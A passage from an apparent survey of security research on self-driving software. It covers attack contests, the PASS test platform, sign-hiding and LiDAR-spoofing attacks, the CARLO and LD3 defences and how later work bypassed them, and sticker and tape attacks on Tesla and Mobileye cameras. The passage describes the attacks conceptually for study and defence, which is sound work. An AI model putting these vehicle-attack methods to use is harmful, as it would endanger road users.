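The organisers also planned a version with a real car running openpilot. The car would stand on a rack while a monitor in front of its windscreen camera showed the road and the pattern. A program would intercept openpilot's steering commands and calculate where a moving car would have gone. In 2021 the organisers expected to rely mainly on simulators, and they proposed the rack again for 2022. The judges could check openpilot's logs to see whether an attack had worked, whereas with a closed commercial car they would have to rely on what appeared on the dashboard.

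In a LiDAR challenge, teams act as defenders. They receive laser scans recorded before an incident and must identify which ones were tampered with. In the easiest version, a scan contains no points. In harder versions, the attacker has shifted the whole point cloud or mixed false points with the real ones. A team might catch a shifted scan by comparing it with the ones before and after, since buildings don't suddenly change position. A car would have to make the same check while driving and without the later scans, so a method that wins the challenge might still be too slow for the road.

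Another type of challenge targets prediction and planning. The team controls other vehicles near the automated car and tries to make it hit another vehicle or the kerb. The team may not steer its vehicles directly into the car. Like the invariants in PlanFuzz, this rule separates a bad decision by the planner from an accident no planner could have avoided.

### Editions up to 2024

From 2022, the organisers planned harder levels that used object-tracking code from Apollo, Autoware and openpilot. In one new challenge, teams had to design a mask for a stop sign so that the car would drive past it. number6 warned teams that hiding the sign in a few camera frames would not work, because the code would continue to track it.

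DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF contest*, an undated notice probably from 2023, describes a similar event held online and in person. For 2024, DEF CON's *AutoDriving CTF* announced new situations from real driving logs, such as jaywalking pedestrians and double-parked vehicles, and a new challenge in which teams write a path planner for tasks that are dangerous for human drivers.

The 2024 edition is the last one with a clear public record, so the contest may have ended. Car hacking still draws interest at DEF CON, where the separate Car Hacking Village contest had 83 teams in August 2026, according to AUTOCRYPT, the security company that won it.

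### Trained people, but no recorded repairs

Neither the organisers' announcements nor the universities' reports mention a flaw in Apollo, Autoware or openpilot that developers repaired because of the contest. This is unsurprising given the design of the challenges. For the software challenges, the organisers planned to imitate parts of a driving stack, such as the code that reads GPS data, and plant flaws in the imitations. Finding these flaws would give teams practice on realistic code but teach them nothing new about Apollo. The truck challenge used a simple driving system built around a common detection network, and the lane and GPS challenges repeated kinds of attack that researchers had already published.

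The challenges with real tracking code were more likely to reveal something new, but the announcements don't report any findings from them.

The organisers said they aimed to raise awareness, teach attack and defence, and build a set of vulnerable components for research. There is some evidence that the teaching worked. Members of the University at Buffalo team, which came fifth in 2021, told Capozziello that they had gained skills they could use elsewhere in security, and that one student in their laboratory had started a research project because of the contest.

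Published research has a better record than the contest of getting companies to act. UC Irvine credits the work of Qi Alfred Chen, who led the winning team in 2020 and helped create the DEF CON event, with prompting more than 30 companies to investigate vulnerabilities. Some confirmed that they were working on fixes. In Anderson's terms, the contest probably added very little to the testing that counts.

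### How an attack plugs into PASS

The 2021 contest ran partly on an early version of PASS, the Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security. Shen and colleagues, at UC Irvine, Baidu Security and the University at Buffalo, presented PASS with their review of 53 papers. Most of those papers reported no tests of a whole vehicle, partly because an automated test car can cost about $250,000. Simulators are far cheaper, but each research group has to adapt one for its own attack. If two groups use different roads, speeds and definitions of success, nobody can compare their results.

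PASS has driving software on one side and a simulated car and road on the other. A program called the bridge carries sensor data to the software and driving commands back to the car. Researchers can add their own attack or defence at three points:

- In the simulated world, they can place an object anywhere, such as a stop sign with a misleading pattern.
- In the bridge, they can change the sensor data, for example to imitate false LiDAR points or a false GPS position. A defence can filter the data at the same point.
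- Inside the driving software, they can replace a part, perhaps with a neural network that contains a backdoor, or add one, such as a check that two sensors agree.

The driving software can be all of Apollo or Autoware, or a simpler system that researchers assemble by listing the parts they want in a text file. The third entry point only works with software that researchers can take apart, which gives open stacks a practical advantage.

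PASS can measure component-level and system-level effects for each run. The component-level figure is usually the share of camera frames that the detection network got wrong. At the system level, the first version recorded collisions and stop-sign violations, including how far the car went past the line.

After the contest, the organisers asked the five winning teams about the platform. All five said it had helped them, but two wanted it as an online service because it needed powerful graphics hardware.

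### Stop signs that the car remembers

Shen and colleagues tried out PASS on attacks that hide a stop sign from the camera. Researchers had studied this kind of attack more than any other, but nobody had tested it on a complete driving system.

They chose three published attacks, all of which put a misleading pattern on the sign. They used the original code for the first, ShapeShifter, and rebuilt the second from its description. They couldn't reproduce the third, so they made the simulated detector miss the sign as often as the original paper reported.

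The car ran a simpler system than Apollo or Autoware, made up of a detection network, a tracker, a planner and a controller. The researchers tested 45 combinations of five speeds, three times of day and three kinds of weather. The detailed results cover different weather and times of day only at 25 mph, where neither affected whether the car stopped.

The table shows the results for ShapeShifter at noon in clear weather, averaged over ten runs at each speed.

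| Speed | Frames in which the detector missed the sign, within 10 m | The same, within 30 m | Runs in which the car stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91.3% | 67.4% | 0% |
| 15 mph | 99.8% | 60.4% | 100% |
| 20 mph | 100% | 68.6% | 100% |
| 25 mph | 100% | 69.2% | 100% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 71.2% | 100% |

At close range, the attack fooled the detector less often at 10 mph than at the other four speeds, but the car ran the stop sign only at 10 mph. Someone judging by the detector results alone would have thought 10 mph the safest speed. The other two attacks never made the car run the sign, although each hid it for 50 frames in a row at 10 mph.

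The researchers attribute this mainly to the tracker, which keeps a list of detected objects. It adds a stop sign after the detector has found it in four frames and removes it only after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds at the camera's 20 frames a second. From far away, where the attacks are weaker, the detector usually finds the sign. The sign is then already on the list, so the car brakes even if the detector misses it later.

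A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why speed matters. The planner decelerates the car at 3.4 m/s², so it has to start braking about 3 metres before the sign at 10 mph and 26 metres before it at 30 mph. In the two seconds the tracker takes to drop a sign, the car travels 9 metres at 10 mph and 27 metres at 30 mph. To prevent any braking at 10 mph, the attack therefore has to hide the sign for roughly the last 12 metres, the range where the attack works best. At 30 mph, it has to start hiding the sign from more than 50 metres away.

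The car stopped even when an attack had hidden the sign for 50 frames, although 40 are enough to remove it from the list. The most likely explanation is that many of these misses came when the car had already stopped or almost stopped.

ShapeShifter failed even at 10 mph when the researchers also gave the tracker the sign's position from a detailed map. This defence is strong on mapped roads, but it wouldn't help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

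### Why fooling 98% of frames may not be enough

In an earlier study that Shen and colleagues cite, Jia and colleagues estimated that an attack could fool the detector up to 98% of the time without affecting tracking. This is possible because a single correct detection can restart the tracker's count.

Suppose the detector's chance of finding the sign is independent in each frame. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames would then have a 1.5% chance (0.9⁴⁰) of hiding it throughout a given 40-frame stretch. At 98%, the chance would be 45%. Real attacks can do better because consecutive images look alike, so misses tend to cluster. ShapeShifter succeeded at 10 mph while fooling only 91.3% of the close-range frames.

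The tracker's settings would help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. The tracker adds a false sign to its list after only four frames and keeps it there for two seconds after the detector last reports it. Shen and colleagues tested only attacks that hide a real sign, so their results are no reason to dismiss attacks that create false objects.

The experiment is also weak evidence about a determined attacker, because none of the three attacks was designed to defeat a tracker, and other researchers have attacked trackers directly. The three detection networks are old, and the tracker's settings came from a research paper, not from Apollo or Autoware. The results don't undermine the findings on the altered traffic cone or the openpilot road patch, since both teams had tested their attack on a driving stack in simulation.

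### How well a simulator predicts the road

All of this took place in a simulator, so its value depends on how closely a simulated stop sign resembles a real one. Shen and colleagues checked this by printing the ShapeShifter pattern, attaching it to a portable stop sign and driving towards it at 10 mph on a closed road. A phone on the windscreen recorded 20 approaches, with the sign in different positions. They ran the detection network on these recordings and on one simulated approach, then compared its confidence scores for the stop sign.

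The correlations averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. By convention, a correlation above 0.5 is strong, and the researchers concluded that the simulator was realistic enough for this kind of test.

That is reasonable for judging roughly where along the road an attack works, but correlation shows only that two sets of values rise and fall together. If the network were always 0.2 more confident in the simulator than on the road, the correlation would be perfect. But this detector counts a sign only at a confidence of 0.3 or more, so it would detect a sign scored 0.4 in the simulator and miss the same sign scored 0.2 on the road. Some of the agreement could also come from the sign looking bigger as the car gets closer, which happens with or without an attack.

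The road test covered one attack at one speed, and no driving software controlled the car. The test therefore couldn't show whether a real car would have stopped in the same runs as the simulated one.

Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues take a less favourable view of simulation in *A Practical Guide to Building a White-Box End-to-End Autonomous Driving Testbed*. They cite recent studies that found gaps between simulated and physical results, and argue that researchers also need to test real vehicles. The two positions are compatible, because a simulator could reproduce the detector's behaviour well and still get the braking wrong.

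### Linking the simulator to real vehicles

Two projects from 2025 try to narrow this gap. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that starts with a simulated car and can pass its driving commands to a physical one. The platform works with Apollo and openpilot, as well as two small laboratory vehicles and several commercial cars, including Teslas and the Xiaomi SU7.

MetAdv comes with 23 attacks that alter sensor data and 10 that put a misleading pattern on an object. It can also turn a harmless scene into dangerous traffic. It uses a language model to identify how another road user could threaten the car, then adds more vehicles to make a collision more likely.

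MetAdv's most unusual feature is that it includes the driver. A person can sit in a driving simulator or a real car while the platform records brain activity, eye movements and every time they take over. The studies of openpilot had to assume that a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, and MetAdv could replace that assumption with measurements. But the paper is a short demonstration that gives no results for drivers or attacks and doesn't show how closely the simulated and physical tests agree.

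The other project is a test vehicle that Tsuruoka and colleagues, mainly at Waseda University in Japan, showed at the VehicleSec symposium in August 2025. They connected Autoware to a drive-by-wire car through the car's internal network. They documented the problems they ran into because poor documentation makes it hard for other groups to build such a vehicle. Their videos show tests of emergency stopping and attacks on pedestrian detection, but the published summary gives no success rates.

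They chose Autoware because the closed software in commercial cars makes it hard to explain a result or repeat a test. If an attack hides a pedestrian from a commercial car's camera and the car brakes anyway, outsiders may not know whether another sensor, the tracker or the emergency braking was responsible. With Autoware, researchers can record each component's output and trace the error from the camera to the brakes.

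## Published attack and defence code

A shared test platform such as PASS is most useful when researchers also publish the code for their attacks and defences, but by 2022 most had not done so. In a survey of 53 papers, Shen and colleagues found released code for only 7 of the 34 papers from security conferences. The share was over 50% for computer vision and machine learning conferences.

Twelve of the papers attacked a sensor directly, for example with a laser or a false satellite signal, and only one of those came with code. This is probably because a sensor attack usually needs home-made hardware. Secrecy doesn't seem to be the reason, since security researchers who attack speech recognition release their code about half the time. Their attacks are mostly sounds, which are easy to share and test on a computer.

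Of the 53 papers in the survey, 48 presented attacks and 8 presented effective defences (3 did both), whereas research on drone security was split almost evenly between the two. All 8 defence papers tried to detect attacks or make them succeed less often, and none tried to prevent them altogether. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since, so it is unclear whether this has changed in papers from 2025 and 2026.

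### What released code makes possible

Published attack code lets other researchers check a result and test new defences against it. One of the few examples is the program that reshaped a traffic cone until Apollo's camera and LiDAR networks both missed it. Its repository, ASGuard-UCI's *MSF-ADV* (2021), has a permissive licence and links to the networks that the program attacks.

Publishing the program also makes misuse easier, because people who could not have worked out the mathematics themselves can run it. They would still have to print the object, make it heavy enough to do damage and find a vehicle with a similar network. The code is also getting old. The repository opened in the summer of 2021 and received its last change a week later. By November 2024 it had ten open issues.

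Hardware plans probably help attackers more than code does, because building the equipment is often the hardest part of a sensor attack. They also help researchers. One group published details of its LiDAR spoofing equipment online, and the team that later made Apollo brake for a false obstacle built on that design. Shen and colleagues want more groups to publish circuit diagrams and parts lists.

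They also suggest releasing code that imitates what the hardware does to the sensor data, for instance by adding a realistic number of false points to a recorded laser scan. This seems the better compromise, because a defender could test thousands of altered scans without owning a laser, while an attacker would still have to build one.

Published defence code lets outsiders check whether a defence works as well as its designers say. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) re-tested three defences against false LiDAR points. They found no source code for any of them, so they rebuilt all three from the published descriptions. Two performed as reported, but ShadowCatcher did much worse. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, its designers had tuned it on their test data and given it the true positions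 of objects, which a real car would not have. Anyone with the original code could check this explanation.

An attacker could use a defence's code to look for a way to bypass the defence. But a description may be enough, as it was for CARLO, one of the two defences that had performed as reported.

### CARLO: checking whether laser beams pass through a car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* introduced CARLO in 2020. CARLO's design began with the question of why a network would classify 60 false points as a nearby car when a real car at that distance returns about 2,000.

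Real cars return few lidar points when they are far away or mostly hidden. Detection networks learn to recognise these sparse cars, but they don't learn to check whether distance or an obstruction explains the missing points. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to an empty spot five to eight metres ahead. All three networks they tested, including the one in Apollo 5.0, still detected every car. The networks also detected all 100 cars moved there from more than 30 metres away. An attacker who knew nothing about the networks could fool them about 80% of the time on average with false points that imitated such cars.

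CARLO uses the fact that a laser beam stops at the first solid thing it hits. Each time the network reports a car, it draws a box around it, and CARLO starts with a quick calculation:

g = points behind the box ÷ all points in the direction of the box

Suppose the scanner records 400 points in that direction. If the car is real, perhaps 380 of them lie on it and 20 lie behind it, so g is 0.05. If the car consists of 60 false points, the other 340 beams pass through and hit whatever is behind it, so g is 0.85.

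This takes about 5 milliseconds per car, but reflections from the ground blur the difference, so CARLO uses it only to settle the obvious cases. For the others, it divides the box into 25-centimetre cubes and works out which ones a beam has crossed:

f = cubes that a beam has crossed ÷ all cubes in the box

The bodywork of a real car keeps the laser out of most of the box, so f is low. In the researchers' data, f was high for fake cars, and the two ranges did not overlap. This second check takes about 100 milliseconds per car, as long as a full scan by a typical LiDAR. CARLO's average time is only 8.5 milliseconds because few cars require the second check.

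CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. In the 2022 survey's comparison, it was the only defence that worked without adding much delay or computing load and without needing training, new data or new hardware.

CARLO's designers also tried to defeat it, assuming an attacker who knew how it worked. They looked for false points that would make the network output a smaller box, with less empty space inside. This failed because they could only move the points as a group, which hardly changed the size of the box.

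### What later tests found

Two later studies tested CARLO against other attacks. Two of CARLO's four designers worked on the study by Hallyburton and colleagues, so it was not an independent test, but they had no obvious reason to make their own defence look bad. The other study, *You Can't See Me* (2022), used lasers to erase a real object's points instead of adding false ones.

| Attack | Tested by | Result with CARLO in place |
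|---|---|---|
| Fake car 5–8 m ahead | *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* | Average success falls from about 80% to 5.5% |
| Fake car 5–8 m ahead | Hallyburton and colleagues | Success falls by a similar amount |
| Fake car 30 m ahead | Hallyburton and colleagues | Succeeds about as often as without CARLO |
| False points behind a real car, so that CARLO rejects the real one | Hallyburton and colleagues | Success rate reaches 40% or more at 50 m |
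| False points behind a real car, so that the network sees a car there | Hallyburton and colleagues | 92.3% to 100% still succeed, depending on the network |
| Real object's points erased | *You Can't See Me* | CARLO does not stop it |

CARLO fails at 30 metres because a car takes up a much narrower angle at that distance, so fewer beams point towards it and there is less evidence of beams passing through a fake one. An attacker could create a fake car far away and let it approach. By the time it was close enough for CARLO to detect, the driving software might already be tracking it and braking.

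The fourth attack in the table exploits a weakness that CARLO itself introduces. When false points appear behind a real car, the beams seem to have passed through it, so CARLO discards the car as a fake.

In the fifth, which Hallyburton and colleagues call the frustum attack, the false points are behind the real car. The real car blocks the laser, so few beams would normally reach the space behind it, and CARLO doesn't flag a second car there. The false points also agree with the camera image, which shows a car in that direction but not exactly how far away it is. Some networks then place the real car at the position of the false points, further away than it is.

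Even without CARLO, adding a camera stopped the simpler attack fairly well. A fake car in an arbitrary place fooled three of the four camera-LiDAR networks less than 5% of the time, but the frustum attack worked on all four. The researchers also used real equipment to place fake points behind a car, but only while the LiDAR under attack was stationary.

CARLO can't defend against erased points because it checks only the objects the network has reported. Its original result has held up but covers a narrow case. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes CARLO as protecting LiDAR-only systems from basic spoofing, particularly close in front of the car.

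### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

The 2019 attack was designed before CARLO existed, and the attackers could ignore whether laser beams passed through their fake car because nothing in Apollo checked. Testing CARLO against that attack therefore shows only that it detects attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from general machine learning. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked largely by making the gradient less useful to an attacker. A defence can do this by adding a step such as rounding, much as Apollo's grid did by accident in the attack on its camera and LiDAR. A network defended this way still makes the same errors, but the usual attack program can no longer find them. Athalye and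 colleagues used smooth approximations of such steps, among other methods, to defeat six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

Most of the defence papers in the 2022 survey lacked an adaptive test, and even an adaptive test can be too narrow. CARLO's designers tested it against an attacker who knew everything about the defence but whose goal was still to create a fake car right in front of the victim. The attacks that succeeded a year later moved the points or had a different goal. A designer who has spent months on one attack may struggle to think of others, which is a good reason to give the code to other people.

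These re-tests date from 2021 and 2022. It is hard to find any adaptive attack since 2025 on a defence built for Apollo, Autoware or openpilot, perhaps only because few people have attempted one.

### LD3: comparing the car's position with the lane lines

Apollo combines satellite positioning, LiDAR and motion sensors to estimate the car's position, so a false satellite signal should do little harm while the LiDAR data contradicts it. FusionRipper, an attack published in 2020, exploits moments when the LiDAR is less certain and the software gives the satellite signal more weight. The attacker follows the car while sending it a slightly wrong position, then increases the error quickly once the car begins to drift. If the false position is too far left, the car steers right, and it may leave the road or enter the oncoming lane.

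Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence called LD3 in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. It uses painted lane lines, which Apollo's camera can detect but Apollo doesn't use for positioning. The lines show how far a car is from the middle of its lane, though not which street it is on.

LD3 compares this distance with the one implied by the car's position on the map, about 20 times a second. It keeps a running total, S, of how much they disagree, in metres:

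new S = old S + disagreement − 0.6, or zero if that is negative

It raises the alarm when S exceeds 0.1. In normal driving the two distances always agreed to within 0.6 metres, so S stays at zero. If they differ by 0.65 metres, S rises by 0.05 with each reading and passes 0.1 at the third, after about 0.15 seconds. A difference of 0.75 metres triggers the alarm immediately.

The car then has to stop, although LD3 has not identified which source is wrong. It brakes at 4 m/s² and steers by a mixture of the two, giving less weight to whichever shows the car further from the centre of the lane. From 27 m/s, the average highway speed in the tests, stopping takes about seven seconds and more than 90 metres. On one highway recording, over 75% of attacks still succeeded when the car braked but kept using the false position.

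The researchers applied FusionRipper to recorded drives in 562 places. Without a defence, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time. LD3 detected every attack, raised no false alarms, and always stopped the car inside its lane. These results slightly overstate LD3's performance, because the researchers chose the alarm settings using the same recordings. A separate 25-kilometre drive at night also produced no misses and no false alarms, but a system that stopped by mistake every 10 kilometres on average would still have about an 8% chance of driving that far without a mistaken stop.

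LD3 also worked in a simulator with Apollo 5.0 and on a car-sized test vehicle running Autoware in a car park. Without LD3, the test vehicle drifted more than two metres before the researchers pressed the emergency button. With it, the vehicle stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane centre.

Neither test covered the whole chain. The simulator had no LiDAR map, so Apollo's sensor fusion couldn't run. Instead, the researchers added a recorded error to the car's position. In the car park, the vehicle moved at no more than 4 m/s and took its lane position from the map. Autoware's lane detector could find the lines in an image but couldn't convert them into distances on the road.

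The researchers also considered two attackers who know about LD3. The first keeps the error just small enough to avoid the alarm. They calculated that this attacker could push the car 0.7 metres sideways, roughly to the lane line. The second also knows exactly when the lane detector will make an unusually large mistake, which raises the figure to between 1.06 and 1.29 metres. The researchers count this as a success for LD3 because they require 1.3 metres for a successful attack on a local road, although the car would be partly in the next lane.

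The other attacker misleads the lane detector with the dirty-looking road patch designed for openpilot. The patch moved the car only 8 centimetres on average while it was stopping. It can affect the steering only by first setting off the alarm, and it would have had no effect on Apollo without LD3. Like CARLO, LD3 gives attackers something new to exploit, in this case a way to make a car stop on a highway.

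LD3 could also fail if someone attacked the satellite signal and the lane lines together. The researchers did not test this but think it would be difficult, because an attacker using FusionRipper can't predict where on the road it will succeed and so wouldn't know where to put the patch. This argument is reasonable, but it would be weaker on a road with several patches.

Shen, Luo and colleagues released videos of their tests, but there is no sign that they released the code, and no outside team appears to have re-tested LD3. The attack and the defence share a lead author, Junjie Shen, whose dissertation, *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2022), has a chapter on each. So LD3 has a better record than CARLO partly because fewer people have tried to defeat it.

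Open code made this work much easier because it let the researchers add LD3 to Apollo and Autoware themselves and use openpilot's lane detection network for the tests on recorded drives.

### Whether the open projects adopted any of this

There is no clear public record that Apollo, Autoware or openpilot has merged CARLO, LD3 or any other published defence against these attacks. According to the CARLO paper, no open-source driving platform in 2020 checked whether laser beams passed through detected objects. Developers may since have added a similar check without crediting a paper, or Baidu may have added one to its internal code. openpilot could not use CARLO or LD3 as they stand, because it has no LiDAR and does not steer by a position on a map.

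Computing time is one obstacle. CARLO takes 8.5 milliseconds per car, so checking 20 cars one after another would take 170 milliseconds, longer than the 100 milliseconds between scans. Running the checks in parallel would help, but the processor already has to run the perception networks. Another defence in the 2022 survey couldn't keep up with the camera and LiDAR.

False alarms are probably a bigger problem. At least 99.5% of the cars CARLO rejected as fake really were fake, but every scan in that test contained a fake car. If CARLO caught 950 fakes in 1,000 scans and also rejected 5 real cars, then on an ordinary road with no fakes it would still reject 5 real cars in 1,000 scans, which take less than two minutes.

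CARLO's designers found that all the real cars it rejected were at least 40 metres away and concluded that these errors would not affect the self-driving car's immediate driving. That is reasonable in a city, especially as tracking software can usually compensate when a car is missed in one scan, but at 97 km/h a car covers 40 metres in a second and a half. CARLO also removed some of the network's own false detections, such as a flower bed classified as a vehicle, which made detection slightly more accurate overall.

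A false alarm from LD3 would stop the car in the middle of the road. Attacks on satellite positioning are rare, so a company might see many needless stops before LD3 prevented a crash. If a truck hit the car during one of those stops, the company would probably be liable, whereas it could blame the attacker if a hostile signal pushed the car off the road.

Someone would also have to maintain the defence. Autoware's developers could fix an integer overflow by correcting a few lines, but LD3 adds code to both positioning and planning, and its thresholds depend on the lane detector's accuracy. Whenever the project changed either module or replaced the lane detector, a developer would need to test the defence again, often after the researchers who know it best had moved to other work. Without released code, Apollo's or Autoware's developers would first have to rebuild the defence from the paper,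 as Hallyburton and colleagues did.

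## Closed systems: what outsiders found in commercial cars

Most cars that can steer or brake on their own run software that only the manufacturer and its suppliers can read. Outsiders have attacked these cars anyway, and their results are the obvious comparison for research on open-source driving software.

### Studying a car without its source code

The simplest way to study a car with closed software is to put an object in front of it and watch how it responds. Researchers can buy, rent or borrow the car, and they don't need access to its code. These black-box tests are slow because someone has to drive past the object again for each attempt.

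Researchers can learn more by extracting the firmware, the software stored in the car's computers. The extracted programs are compiled and lack the comments and most of the names that make source code readable, so researchers have to work out what each part does.

Outsiders can sometimes also break in from a distance. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) describes how researchers remotely reached a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system in 2015 and interfered with driving functions. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

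American copyright law normally forbids bypassing software locks, but an exemption allows good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired car. The exemption does not permit breaking into a manufacturer's servers, and the government reviews it every three years.

Some manufacturers pay for reports through bug bounties. Teams can also win money at the Pwn2Own Automotive contest for working attacks on real vehicle products. Unlike the planted flaws in the AutoDriving contest, the flaws used in winning attacks at Pwn2Own give manufacturers something to repair. VicOne's *From Bug Bounty to Battlefield* says manufacturers handle these flaws through coordinated disclosure. VicOne, which sells car security, estimates that 11% of automotive vulnerabilities are not in the CVE catalogue. The true share is probably higher, because some fixes are never announced.

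### Full access to Tesla's Autopilot computer

The most detailed outside study of a closed driving system is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab had broken into Teslas before, including a Model S that it attacked over a wireless connection in 2016. Tesla sent out an update ten days after receiving the report, according to the lab's *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus*, and introduced code signing, which lets a car reject software that Tesla has not approved.

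For the 2019 study, the researchers used a Model S with software from early 2018. Through a flaw Tesla has since fixed, they had root access, the highest level of permission, to the Autopilot computer. This let them pause and inspect programs and replace the camera's image with their own. They could also reverse-engineer the firmware because Tesla had not encrypted it.

The researchers first tried to control the steering. Forged commands failed because genuine ones carry a timestamp and a counter, so they changed the steering angle inside the program that sends the genuine commands. They could then turn the wheel with a wireless gamepad. They reported no limits on their control of the steering when the car was parked, or when it was driving fast with adaptive cruise control on. Just after the driver had shifted from reverse to drive, the attack worked at up to about 8 km/h.

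openpilot's panda exists to limit this kind of attack. Tesla also had a separate chip between the Autopilot computer and the rest of the car, but the chip passed the altered commands on. The panda's limits are public, whereas the researchers had to break into the car to find out what Tesla's chip would let through.

Even with root access, the researchers had less than openpilot's public repository provides. Tesla had compiled parts of its neural networks into a private format, so they could feed in an image and read the output but could not compute a gradient. Each attempt took at least a second, so testing every pixel of a 1,280 by 960 image separately would take at least two weeks. Someone with the weights can calculate the effect of every pixel at once.

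The standard black-box methods were therefore too slow. The researchers switched to one that starts with 50 altered images and moves each towards the best found so far. They used it to raise the rain-detection network's score from 0.01 to 0.82 with changes that people could hardly see, and the wipers came on. Later they got the same effect by showing a pattern on a television in front of the car.

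A wiper attack is harmless, but it gives some idea of how much protection secret weights provide. Keeping the weights secret made the search much more laborious and ruled out several methods, though a determined team still succeeded.

### Stickers that imitate a lane line

The researchers then made Autopilot lose a lane line, but only with patches so conspicuous that they thought a driver would notice. They concluded that Tesla's lane detection was robust against this attack, probably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

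A network that recognises damaged lane lines may also mistake other marks for lines. Three small squares were enough to make the network detect a lane line in an image. On a real road, the researchers put small stickers across an intersection, where there were no conflicting painted lines, and Autopilot followed the stickers towards the lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers had used root access to find out which marks the network would detect as lines, but repeating the attack doesn't require it.

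The study gives no success rate for the stickers and describes only one intersection, so it is good evidence that the attack can work but doesn't show how often it does.

Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies with its study. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the steering attack in 2017 and released another comprehensive update in 2018, both before it received this report. The flaw the researchers used still worked on software from early 2018, so the 2017 fix can't have closed every way in. The researchers say Tesla fixed that flaw in release 2018.24.

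Tesla did not promise to change its lane detection. It called the sticker attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily take over with the steering wheel or brakes. comma relies on much the same argument for openpilot. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that the study didn't qualify for a Tesla bug bounty, though Tesla praised the effort. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post.

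Tesla handled the two problems much as developers of the open stacks handled theirs. Autoware's developers quickly repaired integer overflows that outsiders reported, but nobody has documented a fix for the altered traffic cone or the openpilot road patch. Whether developers fix a flaw seems to depend more on whether it is a code defect or a learned error than on whether the code is public.

### Black tape on a speed limit sign

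*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that printed signs could consistently mislead a commercial car whose software the researchers could not read. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, reported a much simpler attack on a camera system from Mobileye, a supplier whose cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles.

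The researchers first designed four stickers to fool their own sign-recognition network. They then tested the stickers against two borrowed 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras, and the attack worked almost immediately. They kept removing stickers to see when the attack would fail. Eventually, they needed only a piece of black tape about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign and made the camera read 85.

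On these cars, the driver could set the cruise control to the speed limit the camera had read. When the driver did so, the car began accelerating towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. The attack seemed to work only when the driver first switched the cruise control on.

Mobileye's secret weights offered little protection against this attack, because finding the final version took only tape and patient testing. Simple attacks like this weaken the case for secrecy more than the wiper attack does.

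McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the attack in the autumn of 2019, more than four months before publishing. McAfee said both companies were grateful but had no plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said newer versions already dealt with the problem. A 2020 car with the latest camera resisted the attack in what McAfee called "very limited" testing. Drivers of older cars could get that protection only by buying a newer car. McAfee considered the attack highly academic at the time.

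### Thirty tests on recent cars

A demonstration on one or two cars can't show whether an attack works on cars in general, so Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four commercial car models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They presented the results at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025.

The researchers tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They did not disclose which one they left out or which result belongs to which car. Two of the four could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs; one could recognise both.

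Wang and colleagues used three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which put stickers on a sign so that the software misses it. They rebuilt the attacks with some advice from the original researchers, because none of the original teams had released code. They computed each attack on two publicly available networks and hoped it would transfer to the cars. Trying all six versions on five combinations of car and sign took 30 tests. In each test, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage.

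Only two of the 30 tests succeeded (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% when the original teams tried their attacks on other networks. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked on all three drives. The other 28 tests failed every time.

The original results were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had transferred to other networks 89.8% of the time and had fooled a commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time, yet it produced one of the two successes.

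The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in America in 2023. That looks too high, because the figure counts every car the five brands sold, although the researchers tested one model from each of four. A brand's other models may use different cameras or software.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing its position, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorization. By comparison, the tracker in the PASS experiments dropped a stop sign after two seconds without a detection.

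To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed for the whole approach, because one short lapse lets the car store the sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each period with probability f. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f × f × … × f = fᵐ

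chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. A paper that reported only the average over all frames would give 50% for both.

The researchers measured how well the three hiding attacks worked at different distances and used a version of this formula to estimate the effect of memory at ordinary road speeds.

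| Attack | On the network it was designed for: frames fooled | The same, allowing for memory | On six other networks: frames fooled | The same, allowing for memory | Successful tests on real cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
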